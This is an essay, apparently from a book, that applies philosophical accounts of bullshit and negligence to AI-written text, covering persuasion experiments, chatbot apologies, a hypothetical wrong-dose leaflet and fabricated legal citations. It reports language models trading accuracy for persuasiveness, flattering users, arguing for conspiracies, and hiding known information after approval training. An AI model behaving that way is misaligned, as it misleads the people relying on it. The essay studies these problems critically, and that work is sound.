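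The chess player wants to unsettle his opponent. If he warned only about harmless pieces, his opponent would learn to ignore the pieces he mentioned, so his best policy is to choose which pieces to warn about without regard to how dangerous they are.

Easwaran's category is wider than Frankfurt's, because a shop's warning can be accurate and still be bullshit on Easwaran's theory. He also uses the word without implying that the act is worthless. People often produce something good while aiming at something else. One of his examples is Ern Malley, a poet invented by James McAuley and Harold Stewart. They wrote bullshit poems under Malley's name to discredit a rival for publishing gibberish, and later generations have found those poems more worthy of study than the work the two men published under their own names.

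### Reports and warnings that nobody means

Easwaran's main argument for the value of bullshit concerns paperwork. In a case he takes from David Graeber's book on bullshit jobs, a consultant describes the reports she has to write before a construction firm can build. Each report is 50 to 100 pages long and covers subjects such as trees, sunlight and flood risk. She doubts that the reports serve any purpose, because the buildings are still ugly boxes.

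Easwaran replies that how the buildings look is a poor test of a flood-risk report. If the builder only wants a permit and the official only wants to tick a box, everybody involved is bullshitting. But if the rules are good, the city will still refuse permission for buildings that would make flooding worse. Over the years, the streets will flood less after heavy rain, and fewer people will die. The people who handle the reports don't have to care about this or even know about it, as long as whoever wrote the rules did.

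His other case is Proposition 65, a law that Californian voters passed in 1986. It requires businesses to put up warnings where certain chemicals exceed a level that raises the risk of cancer by one in 100,000. For decades the signs said only that a place contained chemicals known to cause cancer, birth defects or other reproductive harm. They hung in petrol stations, restaurants, blocks of flats and Disneyland, and people often ignored them. Since 2018 the signs have had to name the chemicals, so a tenant can now tell whether a building's fireplaces sometimes give off too much carbon monoxide or its floors give off formaldehyde.

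Many businesses presumably put up the new signs, like the old ones, because they have to. The new signs are more useful because they vary with what is at each place. Likewise, the flood-risk report protects the city only if the consultant's figures come from the actual site, however bored she is when she writes them down.

A language model could write such a report well from a proper survey. It could also write one from only other flood-risk reports, with the right headings and believable figures. If the official never looked past the headings, the second report would serve the builder just as well, but the city would lose its protection. Easwaran's argument therefore supports letting a model do paperwork that nobody cares about only when something still makes the result depend on the facts.

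Easwaran grants that the work might often turn out better if everyone cared about it, but he thinks this is too much to ask of a large society, where thousands of people may each do a small part of a job. He also mentions Erik Olsson, who used formal models by Hegselmann and Krause to argue that a society can stay in touch with the truth despite some bullshit, but that too much would cause fundamental problems.

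### A condolence letter, a grant form and a brainstorm

Suppose a woman's father dies, and two people send her letters that a language model drafted. Her manager sends one because company policy requires it. A friend who is sad for her but bad with words asks for a draft, changes half of it and adds a story about her father's terrible driving. A condolence letter should let the bereaved person know that someone is thinking of her and is sorry. The manager is trying to comply with company policy instead, so his letter is bullshit on Easwaran's theory. The friend wants her to know he is thinking of her and is sorry, and he means it, so his letter is earnest even though a language model drafted it.

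Both letters may comfort her, but she may lose that comfort if she finds out how they were written. Easwaran says that it would feel like bullshit to learn that a loved one had used a chatbot to compose a heartfelt letter. One reason may be that such a letter is normally evidence that the sender spent half an hour thinking about you. He adds that this could change if everyone knew what was going on, and compares it to singing someone a Paul McCartney song instead of writing your own. Printed sympathy cards already work like this, since nobody thinks the sender wrote the verse. The friend's letter is probably better than a card and certainly better than silence, but it may be worse than three clumsy sentences he wrote himself.

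Suppose a village choir applies for £500 towards a piano. On the form, the secretary has to state what the piano costs, how many people sing in the choir, and how the project "advances the funder's vision". She wants the money, but this alone doesn't make her application bullshit. Easwaran makes the same point about Shakespeare. His plays weren't bullshit just because he hoped to make money from them, since the money depended on audiences responding to them as plays. Likewise, the secretary can honestly try to get the money by showing that the choir deserves it.

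She probably has no thoughts about the funder's vision, so she has a model write that paragraph. The result is bullshit, but fairly harmless if the funder doesn't rely on it. Inventing the number of singers would be more harmful, because the funder needs that figure to choose between applicants. The paragraph might give the choir an advantage while few other applicants use a model. Once they all do, every application will include a smooth paragraph about the vision, and the funder will learn nothing from them. The choir still can't safely leave it out, so the sensible remedy is for the funder to drop the question.

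On this theory, a brainstorm isn't bullshit as long as everyone treats it as a brainstorm. The aim is to produce ideas, and nobody has to believe them. Brainstorming also suits an unreliable source. Suppose a café owner asks a model for twenty names, and each has a one-in-ten chance of being good. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one is good is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. It would be lower if the names were all variations on the same pun. By contrast, if a travel list has twenty entries, each with an independent nine-in-ten chance of being right, the probability that all of them are right is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. The café owner can use a source whose suggestions are mostly bad because she needs only one good name and can recognise it.

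### Apologies

An apology can be useless without being false. *Chatbot apologies* reproduces an exchange in which a user began a conversation with Microsoft Copilot by complaining that a wrong answer from the other day had cost $130. Copilot replied that it was really sorry to hear that, understood how frustrating this could be, and considered the user's trust important.

*Chatbot apologies* measures such replies against the philosopher Nick Smith's ideal of a full apology, in which the person responsible accepts the blame, regrets the wrong, tries to make up for it and promises not to do it again. At the other extreme is a bank's recorded apology for keeping you on hold. The paper concludes that a chatbot's apology is at best of this second kind, even when it is longer and more specific. Chatbots often apologise because a user complains, whether or not they have made a mistake. Many also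 forget a conversation once it is over, so they can't keep a promise to do better.

The point about memory is weaker now that some systems carry information from one conversation to the next, as the paper acknowledges. But remembering a complaint counts as reform only if it changes what the system does next time.

We often treat a chatbot's statements as if a person had made them, but the paper explains why this works less well for its apologies. A pretence can direct attention to something real, as when someone finds a star by looking above Orion's belt without believing that there is a hunter in the sky. Treating a chatbot's statement as a person's testimony similarly directs attention to a claim about the world, which may be true. Treating its apology as sincere only leads us to imagine things about the chatbot. The paper allows that this could change if chatbots apologised more for serious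 mistakes and refused to apologise when they had made none, because we could then learn from an apology whether the chatbot had made a mistake and how serious it was.

An empty apology can still be effective for the company. *Chatbot apologies* mentions research in which people judged a robot to be more competent and more likeable after it apologised. If Copilot's reply kept the user as a customer, it worked for Microsoft, but the user had still lost $130.

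### Practice in sounding like a scholar

Teachers of writing have defended some bullshit because of what it does for the writer. In *A Kind Word for Bullshit*, Eubanks and Schaeffer (2008) argue that the category has typical and less typical members, just as robins are more typical birds than ospreys. A typical bullshitter deliberately misrepresents himself, treats doing so as a game, and is probably saying something false. Academic writing is at the edge of the category. Scholars seldom try to deceive anyone about the content, but they adopt the tone of a dispassionate expert, partly to build a reputation that brings jobs and grants.

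Students have to adopt this tone before they have the expertise. Eubanks and Schaeffer compare them to the pupils of Isocrates, a teacher of rhetoric in ancient Athens. He told his pupils to present themselves as virtuous, and expected them to discover that they could do this convincingly only by becoming virtuous. In the same way, a student who tries to sound like a scholar may gradually learn to think like one. Eubanks and Schaeffer call this productive bullshit, which "ultimately produces better thought and better selves".

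They don't defend all student bullshit. They are fairly relaxed about the student who writes cleverly about a book he hasn't read, since even he knows this doesn't replace reading it. They worry more about the student who competently does everything the teacher asks but cares about none of it. They call this "disengagement" and regard it as worse than a lie.

Their defence doesn't carry over easily to AI text, because the good it describes comes from the effort of writing. A language model can produce the scholar's tone at once, and a student who hands in the result has had no practice in writing that way. The defence does cover a student who questions the model's draft and rewrites it. A chemist who has real results but struggles with academic English doesn't need the defence, because the tone is only an obstacle for her and using a model to supply it misrepresents very little.

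### When working well counts against a text

A persuasive text can work by leading its readers away from the truth, in which case making it more effective makes it worse for them. Experiments on political persuasion show how this can happen without anyone trying to deceive.

The largest experiments are by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, later published in *Science*. In them, 76,977 UK adults talked with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. The researchers told each model which side to argue for and randomly assigned it one of eight strategies, such as telling stories or presenting facts and evidence. Participants rated their agreement with the model's position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The researchers then compared the participants' average opinion afterwards with that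 of a control group who had no persuasive conversation.

The conversations averaged nine minutes and moved opinion by 9.4 points in the average condition. Presenting facts and evidence was the most persuasive strategy, at 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the researchers told the model only to be persuasive. Talking with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it wrote, and more than a third of the effect remained a month later. Tailoring the arguments to the individual added less than half a point.

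The researchers also used a model with web search to rate the accuracy of 466,769 claims from the conversations, and its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. It rated 81% of the claims as more accurate than not. But several changes that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. The table gives the effects in percentage points.

| Change | Persuasion | Share of claims rated accurate |
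|---|---|---|
| Selecting the replies that a second model predicts will persuade (open models) | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| OpenAI's own changes to GPT-4o between August 2024 and March 2025 | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Training open models to imitate persuasive conversations | +0.3 (not significant) | +4.9 |
| Telling a Llama model to use made-up information | −0.7 (not significant) | −2.5 |

The last row suggests that the false claims weren't what persuaded people. Models persuaded by making many claims, with each extra claim adding about 0.3 points, and Hackenburg and colleagues think the inaccuracy was probably a by-product. This is closer to Frankfurt's bullshitter than to a liar, because the model produces whatever seems to support its side, and some of it happens to be false. The researchers estimate that a model with all the most persuasive settings would move opinion by 15.9 points. It would make about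 22 claims in a conversation, with six or seven of them (30%) inaccurate, compared with an average of about six claims, with about one (16%) inaccurate.

False claims seem to help persuasion more when the conclusion is false. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and had GPT-4o argue for or against it. Arguing for the theory raised belief by 11.9 points on a 100-point scale, and arguing against it lowered belief by 12.9. When the researchers told the model to use only accurate arguments, it lowered belief by about as much as before (11.0 points) but raised it by only 4.6.

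The two studies are compatible. On most political issues there are true things to say for either side, so a persuader can do well without false ones. Someone arguing that the government controls people with aircraft trails has few true things to say. But an instruction to be accurate isn't a complete remedy. Belief in the theories still rose a little, perhaps because a selection of true statements can mislead. In Nature Asia (2025), Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai, commenting on a separate study of voters, warn of "uneven inaccuracies even under explicit instructions to remain truthful".

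How impressive the effects are depends on the comparison. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven newer models on 19,145 people. In one experiment, talking with a chatbot raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay the lower in-state rate of college tuition by about 20 percentage points, while a campaign video raised it by 13.5. But the video lasted a minute at most, and the chatbots typically wrote about 600 words. The chatbots were also talking to survey participants, and a voter at home might end the conversation early. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) makes a stricter comparison, between AI and professional canvassers. The canvassers moved opinion by 6.9 points, and the AI moved it by 5.9 points more.

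A campaign usually wants people to act as well as agree. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), conversations with AI raised the share of people who signed a real petition by more than ten percentage points. But the effects on attitudes and on behaviour were uncorrelated, so a campaign that chose the chatbot that shifted opinions most might miss the one that led the most people to act.

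People who ask for advice want the right answer, but they are poor judges of whether they are getting it. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had participants discuss reasoning questions with an AI adviser that always argued for the right answer or always argued for the wrong one. When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, they came to follow the helpful adviser 67% of the time and the misleading one 21% of the time. Without this feedback, the misleading adviser persuaded them 48% of the time and the helpful one 38%, though the researchers regard the two as equally persuasive. Flattery was the tactic most closely associated with successful persuasion.

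## Deciding whether producing or passing on bullshit is wrong

A text can work well for its sender and leave its readers worse off, as happened in the persuasion experiments. That alone doesn't show the sender wronged them, since a doctor's careful advice can also turn out badly. Frankfurt thought bullshitting is wrong whatever the outcome, and his writings contain three reasons for this view.

### Frankfurt's reasons

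The best-known objection to bullshit is that it is a greater enemy of the truth than lies are. A liar has to think he knows the truth, and a good one fits his falsehood to the facts around it, whereas a bullshitter ignores the truth entirely. Frankfurt is comparing habits here more than single remarks. *On bullshit* quotes a character in an Eric Ambler novel whose father taught him, "Never tell a lie when you can bullshit your way through." Someone who follows this advice will make up as much as the situation requires, including the background. A single piece of bullshit may still be a smaller wrong than a single lie. Johnson, in *Bullshit Advertising*, thinks it generally is, partly because what a bullshitter says is less likely to be false.

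Frankfurt also thought that bullshitting damages the bullshitter. Liars have to keep track of the facts, but a person who gets used to saying whatever suits him may lose the habit of attending to them. Third, Frankfurt argued in his 2002 reply to Cohen that civilised life and its institutions depend on respect for the difference between true and false. *The Wrong of Bullshit* (Harris, 2023) quotes him as saying that the bullshitter squanders an "indispensable human treasure".

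The argument about institutions applies directly to text from a machine, because courts and hospitals suffer if people can't rely on what they read, whoever or whatever wrote it. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024) raise a similar worry in *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?*, describing the risks of what they call "careless speech" by language models as cumulative and long-term.

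The comparison with lying applies only in part. When a model doesn't track truth on some question, its text is as unresponsive to the facts as a bullshitter's. But Frankfurt also blames the bullshitter for ignoring something he could have respected, and it makes no sense to blame a program for that. *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise* (2026) points out that current AI systems can neither lie nor con, but that the organisations that deploy them have interests and may know the truth.

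Frankfurt's argument about habits applies mostly to people. Answering another question doesn't make a model more careless, because it doesn't change the model's weights. Researchers did produce a comparable effect in Llama-3-8b by training it for approval, after which it mostly stopped reporting the information it had. An employee who publishes unread drafts every day could lose the habit of paying attention to what is true, as Frankfurt describes, though Frankfurt offers no evidence of how often this happens.

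### Bullshit with a good excuse

Harris objects that none of this makes bullshit wrong in every case. In one example, a father believes that nobody can know whether there is an afterlife, but he describes one to comfort his daughter when her dog dies. At that moment he doesn't care whether what he says is true, and he hides this from her so that the comfort will work. Harris thinks the father may even deserve praise. In another example, an intelligence agent infiltrating an enemy of the state has to pose, without preparation, as an expert in a field she knows nothing about.

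Harris also argues that bullshit need not always be wrong, even if it is worse than lying. We sometimes think a lie is justified, for instance when it prevents an attack on someone, and something worse than a justified act can still be justified itself.

This is correct, but it doesn't establish that any bullshit is justified, because what justifies a lie may be missing from bullshit. Suppose a violent man is looking for his wife and asks a neighbour where she is hiding. If the neighbour knows that she is at her sister's, he can send the man to the railway station instead. That lie is justified partly because the neighbour pays attention to the truth. If he named the first place that came into his head, without caring whether she was there, he might send the man straight to her.

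Justified bullshit must have a good result that doesn't depend on whether the statement is true. The father's case meets this condition, since his daughter will feel better either way. The agent's case is less clear-cut because a real expert might catch her mistakes, so she has to care about the facts as far as they affect her cover. Frankfurt allows his bullshitter that much interest in them, though. Someone could still object that the father deceived a child, but that objection is to deceit and would apply equally to a comforting lie.

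Many more cases involve politeness. In "On Letting It Slide" (2006), the philosopher Scott Kimbrough argued that we tolerate bullshit because we can't do without it. Beck's *On Bullshit, Psychology, and Theology, Part 3* illustrates this with a husband whose wife asks whether she looks fat. He says no, as he would have whatever he thought. He is only trying to be kind, not to report or conceal how she looks. Kimbrough also thought that an apology made to restore peace, with no concern for whether it is sincere, can be better than no apology.

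Johnson replies that one can stay civil by keeping hurtful thoughts to oneself. That doesn't work when somebody asks a direct question, as the wife did, because silence would be an answer. Kimbrough's defence seems right about such cases. Another of Beck's examples, answering "Good" when someone asks how you are, hardly needs a defence. Both people know this is a greeting, so nobody is hiding anything, and it resembles the talk in Frankfurt's bull session.

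Kimbrough goes further and defends bullshit in advertising. Advertisers have a job to do, he says, and "anyone taken in by a line of bullshit deserves their fate". Johnson answers that liars also have jobs to do, and that their victims can be just as lazy. People who give their bank details to a fraudster may have been foolish, but the fraudster still wronged them. Johnson's reply seems decisive. The husband answered for his wife's benefit, whereas the advertiser bullshits for his own, however credulous the customer is.

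### Putting another interest before the truth

Johnson thinks all bullshit is wrong, but this is partly a result of how he defines it. On his definition, a person is bullshitting if and only if:

1. he asserts something, openly or by implication;
2. in asserting it, or in coming to believe it, he puts some competing interest before an impartial interest in what is true;
3. he has no reason that excuses this; and
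4. if he asserts it openly, he doesn't believe it is false, since otherwise he would be lying.

The second condition covers people who believe what they say but reached the belief by ignoring evidence they didn't like. It doesn't cover everyone with an ulterior motive. A scientist who publishes sound research for fame isn't bullshitting, because she needs to find the truth to become famous.

Johnson illustrates the third condition with hostages whose captors force them at gunpoint to declare a verse of the Koran true without knowing what it says. The hostages care more about surviving than about the verse, but they have an excuse, so Johnson doesn't call their statement bullshit.

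If comforting a grieving child is also an excuse, then the father isn't bullshitting in Johnson's sense. Harris would say that he is bullshitting but does nothing wrong, so the two would disagree only about whether to call it bullshitting. On Johnson's definition, AI bullshit is necessarily bad, but a critic has to rule out every good excuse before calling something bullshit, and pointing to how a language model works would not be enough to do that.

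The most useful part of Johnson's definition is its question about competing interests. The Tasmanian tour company wanted fresh content, and whoever wrote its list put that ahead of checking whether the springs existed. Wanting fresh content is fine, as is wanting to please users, which developers do when they train a model on people's ratings, but it becomes a problem when people let such an aim determine a text's factual claims.

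### Negligence

Harris concludes that bullshit as such is wrong only when it is negligent. A roofer who throws rubble into a busy street without checking for pedestrians may be ignorant, lazy, unimaginative or even malicious, but she is negligent because she didn't check. Similarly, someone who makes a claim without caring whether it is true does wrong if a reasonable person in that position would have taken more care to avoid harming others.

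This allows Harris to blame people who don't know that they are bullshitting. Frankfurt's bullshitter hides his indifference, so he has to be aware of it. Harris argues that, on Frankfurt's account, a lifelong bullshitter who had lost touch with reality would escape blame because he could no longer be aware of his indifference, which would be like excusing drunk drivers because they had been drinking heavily for years. The argument isn't conclusive, since people can lose track of the facts and still know that they don't care about them. But many people do pass on nonsense without noticing, and this is easy to do with fluent text that a program wrote in seconds.

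In another of Harris's examples, a guest at a shared lunch asks the person serving whether a dish contains peanut oil. He takes this for small talk and says no, without knowing or caring. The dish does contain it, and the guest, who is allergic, ends up in hospital. The linguist Chris Heffer has argued that only people with a specific duty of care about what they say can be negligent in this way. Harris disagrees, because the server was ignorant of something that is arguably common knowledge, and his answer put the guest in serious danger. People do owe more care if they have led others to expect it, even tacitly. A teacher who can't answer a question should admit it and return to the subject in a later class, which the incurious Mrs Smith would never do.

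Negligence doesn't require any particular state of mind, but this doesn't mean a program can be negligent. The standard is what a reasonable person would have done, and it makes sense to apply it only to those who can owe care to others and answer for failing to take it. American defamation law takes a similar approach. According to *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), liability for a language model's false statement depends on the fault of a human actor, whether a person or a program composed the words.

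### A leaflet with one wrong dose

Suppose a health charity wants a leaflet about fever in small children, and an assistant with no medical training has a chatbot write it. The leaflet is clear and nearly all of it is right, but it tells parents to give two-year-olds 10 ml of a syrup, the dose for older children, when the instructions on the bottle say 5 ml. The charity prints the leaflet under its own name, and a father posts a photo of his copy to a group of other parents.

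The developer never saw the leaflet, so nobody can expect it to have corrected the dose. But it knows that people ask chatbots about medicines and that a wrong answer can injure someone. It could test its model on doses, train it to look them up or state that it hasn't, and tell users how often it gets them wrong. When the University of Oxford (2024) announced the paper by Wachter and colleagues, it listed similar steps, such as being open about a model's limitations and building fact checking and confidence scores into its output. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), a law paper, argues that developers probably owe more care than everyday users because they are experts, and may owe it to the general public as well as to their customers.

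The same paper predicts that developers will argue that AI is so useful that even large risks are small by comparison. This is a poor defence. The roofer can't excuse herself by pointing out how useful roofs are, because she could have mended the roof and looked down first. The risk should be compared with the burden of taking the precaution that would have reduced it.

A developer might also argue that the charity's decision to publish broke the causal chain between the model and the injury. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* would allow this kind of defence only for sophisticated jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards), and asking for a health leaflet isn't jailbreaking. Still, one wrong dose doesn't prove that the developer was negligent, because every current model makes some errors. A developer that had taken reasonable steps to test its model, warn its users and fix the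 faults it found would not have been negligent.

The assistant could have prevented the error in a few minutes by giving the model the manufacturer's instructions and then comparing every number in the draft with them. Germani and Spitale (2026), in *The Ethics of Prompt Engineering*, distinguish between asking a model to supply knowledge and giving it knowledge to work with. A physician, for example, might give the model the current evidence about a treatment and ask it to explain this to patients in plain language. Germani and Spitale also note that assigning a role doesn't give a model expertise it lacks, so telling it to write as an experienced paediatrician would not have replaced these steps.

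They also say that people who know little about a subject can use these systems responsibly by asking for primary sources and checking them, provided they understand how the system works and where it fails. People who lack that understanding, or have less practice finding information, may struggle to tell whether these safeguards have worked. Even an assistant who was good at all this might not realise that doses depend on age. She couldn't reasonably be expected to catch every medical error, but she could meet most of her obligation by telling the charity that a chatbot wrote the draft and that nobody qualified had read it.

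The charity owed the most care in this case. Parents trust the leaflet because the charity's name is on it, and few of them could judge it for themselves. Printing it under that name gives the kind of tacit assurance Harris has in mind. The charity could reasonably be expected to have a pharmacist or nurse read every leaflet that mentions a dose, whoever drafted it. It should also have a way for readers to report mistakes and be able to withdraw a leaflet quickly. If a competent pharmacist had checked the leaflet and overlooked the dose, the charity might not have been negligent, because careful people sometimes miss things. If a nurse had reported the error and the charity had kept handing out copies, it would be much more to blame than for the original oversight.

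Heffer would probably excuse the father. He holds that ordinary readers who repeat false news from a generally reliable source may be irresponsible in what they believe, but aren't negligent. Harris is stricter and thinks gullible people spread more bullshit than deliberate bullshitters do, because they mean well and their friends trust them, though he gives no figures. Harris's remedy comes from early Indian Buddhist philosophers, who advised accepting what others tell us only provisionally until our own experience confirms it.

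Taken literally, this would mean that nobody knows a vaccine is safe without having run the trials, and Harris accepts that. But Harris also allows us to rely on experts in practical matters, as the father did. A health charity is a sensible source for a leaflet on fever, so he wasn't negligent in sharing it. He would have been negligent if he had noticed that the bottle gave a different dose and said nothing. The case would also be different if he had found the advice in an anonymous post, or had said that he had checked it himself. If he had shared a link instead of a photograph, the other parents would have seen any later correction, but sharing a link seems more like good practice than a duty.

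These responsibilities don't add up to a fixed total. The assistant was no less careless because the charity was careless too, and each could have prevented the injury alone. Courts, however, often have to divide blame into percentages. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in cases of accidental harm involving AI, including one about a weight-loss plan. About 36% assigned some of the fault to the AI system itself. The researchers then told them that the system was not a legal person and couldn't bear any fault, and asked them to divide the fault again. In 27% to 73% of the cases where a participant had blamed the AI, depending on the calculation, some of that blame moved to the victim or to the person who had used the AI.

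If this happened with the leaflet, some of the blame could fall on a mother who gave her child the dose the charity recommended. The shorthand "the AI got the dose wrong" can therefore do harm by drawing attention away from the people who could have checked the dose.

### Concealing a lack of care

One may object that bullshitters do wrong by deceiving people rather than by being negligent. Suppose the chatbot had given the right dose and nobody at the charity had checked it. No child would have been hurt, but parents would have trusted the leaflet because they assumed someone had checked it. It seems the charity would still have wronged them.

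The negligence account can explain part of this. A roofer who throws rubble without looking is careless even if it happens to miss everyone, and the charity was careless too. Nguyen and colleagues note that a legal claim for negligence generally requires actual damage. But we can criticise people morally for putting others at risk even when no harm results.

Risk can't explain why bullshit is wrong in cases where there was hardly any. The reporter who guessed the attendance at the village fair endangered nobody, but his readers could fairly complain that he had presented a guess as something he had found out. Reitsma's account in *Bullshitting as Deceptive Insinuation* (2025) fits this complaint. He sets aside Frankfurt's idea that the bullshitter's carelessness is what matters, and says that a bullshitter deceives people by insinuation, typically by implying that he is speaking in good faith.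 A poker player who bluffs also misleads people, but he doesn't wrong them, because everyone at the table has accepted bluffing, whereas the reporter's readers haven't accepted being misled. Reitsma argues that duping people is wrong because it fails to treat them with the dignity they deserve. Johnson similarly argues, following Kant, that bullshitters put their own aims above what other people need in order to make rational choices.

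Harris can reply that we blame deliberate manipulators for their manipulation, not for bullshitting itself. This may save the definition, but anyone judging the charity also needs to consider the deception, whatever we call it. It is better to ask separately whether the people responsible took reasonable care and whether they falsely led readers to believe they had.

The answers can differ. If the charity's director sincerely but carelessly assumed a nurse had read the leaflet, he was negligent but didn't deceive anyone on purpose. If he knew nobody had read it and relied on the charity's good name to suggest otherwise, he was deceiving parents, even if every word was true, and the leaflet would be hard bullshit. Printing "checked by our medical team" on it would simply be a lie. Deception isn't always wrong, as the father who described an afterlife shows, but the director can't claim he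 was hiding the lack of a check for the parents' own good.

This also explains what was wrong with recommending Hastings Caves and Thermal Springs, even though the place exists. The company and its contractor apparently took the same risk with readers of that entry as with readers of the Weldborough entry, but this time they were lucky. On the available evidence, they were careless rather than deceitful.

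## Finding the conditions under which AI text does harm

The tour company's two unchecked entries show that the care put into a text doesn't reliably predict how much damage it does. The damage also depends on what readers do with the text and whether somebody catches the mistake first.

### Five questions about a text

1. Will readers take the text as a claim of fact? A falsehood can hardly mislead people who know they are reading fiction. But one audience can contain several kinds of reader. Easwaran notes that some people listening to the Fourth of July orator may come to believe what he says about the founders, while others roll their eyes. Something has gone wrong at this point when a person repeats a joke or a made-up example as news.
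2. Will they act on it? Someone who believes in the springs at Weldborough but never visits Tasmania loses almost nothing. The damage is obvious when drivers make a wasted detour, and much harder to see when inaccurate claims shift political opinions, as in the persuasion experiments.
3. Can they check it cheaply? They have to be able to do it before they act, with the skills they have. One call to the pub was enough for the springs, but few patients can check a translated leaflet. The sign of failure is a reader who discovers the error by suffering from it.
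4. Has a responsible checker done so? One good check can protect every reader, which matters most when readers can't check for themselves. When this goes wrong, it often turns out that two people each thought the other had looked.
5. How costly is an error? The cost depends on how many people the error reaches and whether anyone can undo it. A wasted drive is over by evening, but an overdose may not be. Rare and serious errors are easy to overlook, because the text will have worked many times before it fails.

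This order saves work because it hardly matters whether anyone has checked a text that nobody will believe or act on. We can rule out the designer's eighty words about the weather immediately. The charity's leaflet on fever meets every condition because parents believe it and give the dose it states, few of them would compare that dose with the one on the bottle, nobody qualified has read the leaflet, and the patient is two years old.

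### When a check is worth its cost

Some simple arithmetic shows how these answers combine. Suppose a travel guide makes 40 claims, each with a 2% chance of being wrong, and the errors are independent. The probability that at least one claim is wrong is

1 − 0.98⁴⁰ ≈ 0.55.

A guide that is right 98% of the time is therefore more likely than not to contain an error. Now suppose that each error costs £200 and that a check catches 90% of errors. Checking one claim prevents an expected loss of 0.02 × 0.9 × £200, or £3.60, so it pays if the check costs less than that. In general, a check pays when

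cost of the check < error rate × share of errors caught × cost of an error.

Checking all 40 claims this way would reduce the chance of a remaining error from 55% to about 8%.

The table applies the same formula to other texts, with invented but not absurd figures.

| Claim | Error rate | Cost of an error | Share caught | Check pays below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A "fact" in a joke | 50% | £0.01 | 90% | less than half a penny |
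| An entry in a travel guide | 2% | £200 | 90% | £3.60 |
| A clause in a contract | 2% | £20,000 | 90% | £360 |
| A drug dose in a leaflet | 0.1% | £2,000,000 | 90% | £1,800 |

The dose is the most accurate text here, but it deserves the most thorough check because a leaflet can repeat one mistake to thousands of parents. The joke is the only text not worth checking, even though it is the least accurate.

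The model's most serious omission is that the person who would have to pay for a check is often not the person who suffers from the error. The tour company would have paid for the phone call to Weldborough, but the drivers paid for the petrol. A check can therefore be well worth its cost to everybody as a group and still look like a waste of money to the publisher. This is one reason to hold publishers to a standard of reasonable care instead of letting them decide based on what a check would cost or save them.

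The assumption that errors are independent is also doubtful. If a model has confused two towns, everything it writes about one of them may be wrong. Suppose the 40 claims come in four groups of ten, and each group is either entirely right or, with a probability of 2%, entirely wrong. The chance of any error falls to about 8%, but a guide with any errors has at least ten. The expected number of errors is 0.8 in both cases, so someone who samples a few guides could easily think they are more accurate than they are.

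Checks also catch some kinds of error more reliably than others. A misspelt name is easier to spot than a plausible wrong dose. The formula leaves out the harm that delay can cause, such as when parents have no advice about fever while the charity waits for a pharmacist. It also leaves out the complaint of readers whom a publisher misled about its checking but who came to no harm.

### Invented cases in court filings

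Invented cases in court filings have become the best-documented harm from AI text. A judge will take a citation as a claim that a court decided the case, and may rely on it. Yet court filings ought to be a fairly safe place to use a language model, because looking up a case takes minutes and the lawyer who signs the brief is responsible for its contents.

The first famous example was *Mata v. Avianca*, in New York in 2023. Two lawyers filed a brief full of decisions that ChatGPT had made up. According to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), one was "Varghese v. China Southern Airlines", which a federal appeals court had supposedly decided in 2018. Nadia Hicks's *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (2026) quotes the judge's remark that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law.'" He imposed a penalty of $5,000. Vaquill AI (2026), a company that supplies American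 legal data, notes that he found the lawyers had acted in bad faith, partly because they had made false and misleading statements to the court.

Willison (2025), in *AI Hallucination Cases*, recalls hoping that the story would spread far enough to inoculate other lawyers. It spread but did not have that effect. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris profiled in Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026), keeps a public database of decisions that deal with hallucinated material. It contained 116 cases from 12 countries in May 2025, 1,352 cases by April 2026, and 2,184 by 10 October, of which 1,492 were American. American entries involving a lawyer rose from 4 in 2023 and 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in the part of 2026 that Vaquill AI counted. In Britain, the barrister Matthew Lee keeps a separate list, which reached 100 suspected and confirmed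 cases in October (*100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, 2026).

These counts of decisions don't show how often AI-assisted filings go wrong. Charlotin warns that the database leaves out the "necessarily wider" universe of fake citations, and UNC Law Library finds it "somewhat chilling" that we see only the people who got caught. AI use has also grown. In a survey Hicks cites, 96% of law firms' summer associates said they used it at work in 2026, up from 80% a year earlier. Judges and opponents have presumably become more suspicious too. The number of known cases could therefore have risen even if the average filing had become safer.

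The penalties vary widely. Vaquill AI found a professional sanction in 116 of the 587 American entries involving a lawyer, and a monetary penalty in 158. The median was $3,000 and the largest was $110,204, though some of these amounts are legal fees, not fines. Law Times' *Lawyer who used AI-fabricated citations hit with $31,150 in costs to LSO* (2026) reports an award that an expert called the highest from any Canadian court or tribunal. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that a federal judge in New York ended a case as a sanction for false AI citations and later ordered the lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered them. A Florida appeals court found at least 46 hallucinations in one lawyer's filings, according to Law360 Pulse's *Fla. Attorney Fined, Referred To Bar For Unapologetic AI Use*.

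Several courts have said they would have been more lenient if the lawyers had been candid. In June 2026 the federal appeals court for the western states fined two lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months. It wrote that lesser sanctions might have been enough if the lawyers had disclosed their use of AI and apologised when they first tried to correct the filing. These judges are right to treat carelessness and concealment as separate faults.

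Such an easy check is so often missed because, in most cases, nobody suitable was there to do it. People representing themselves account for 885 of the American entries, and they may not know where to look up a case or what a real citation should look like. Their only alternative to a chatbot may be no help at all.

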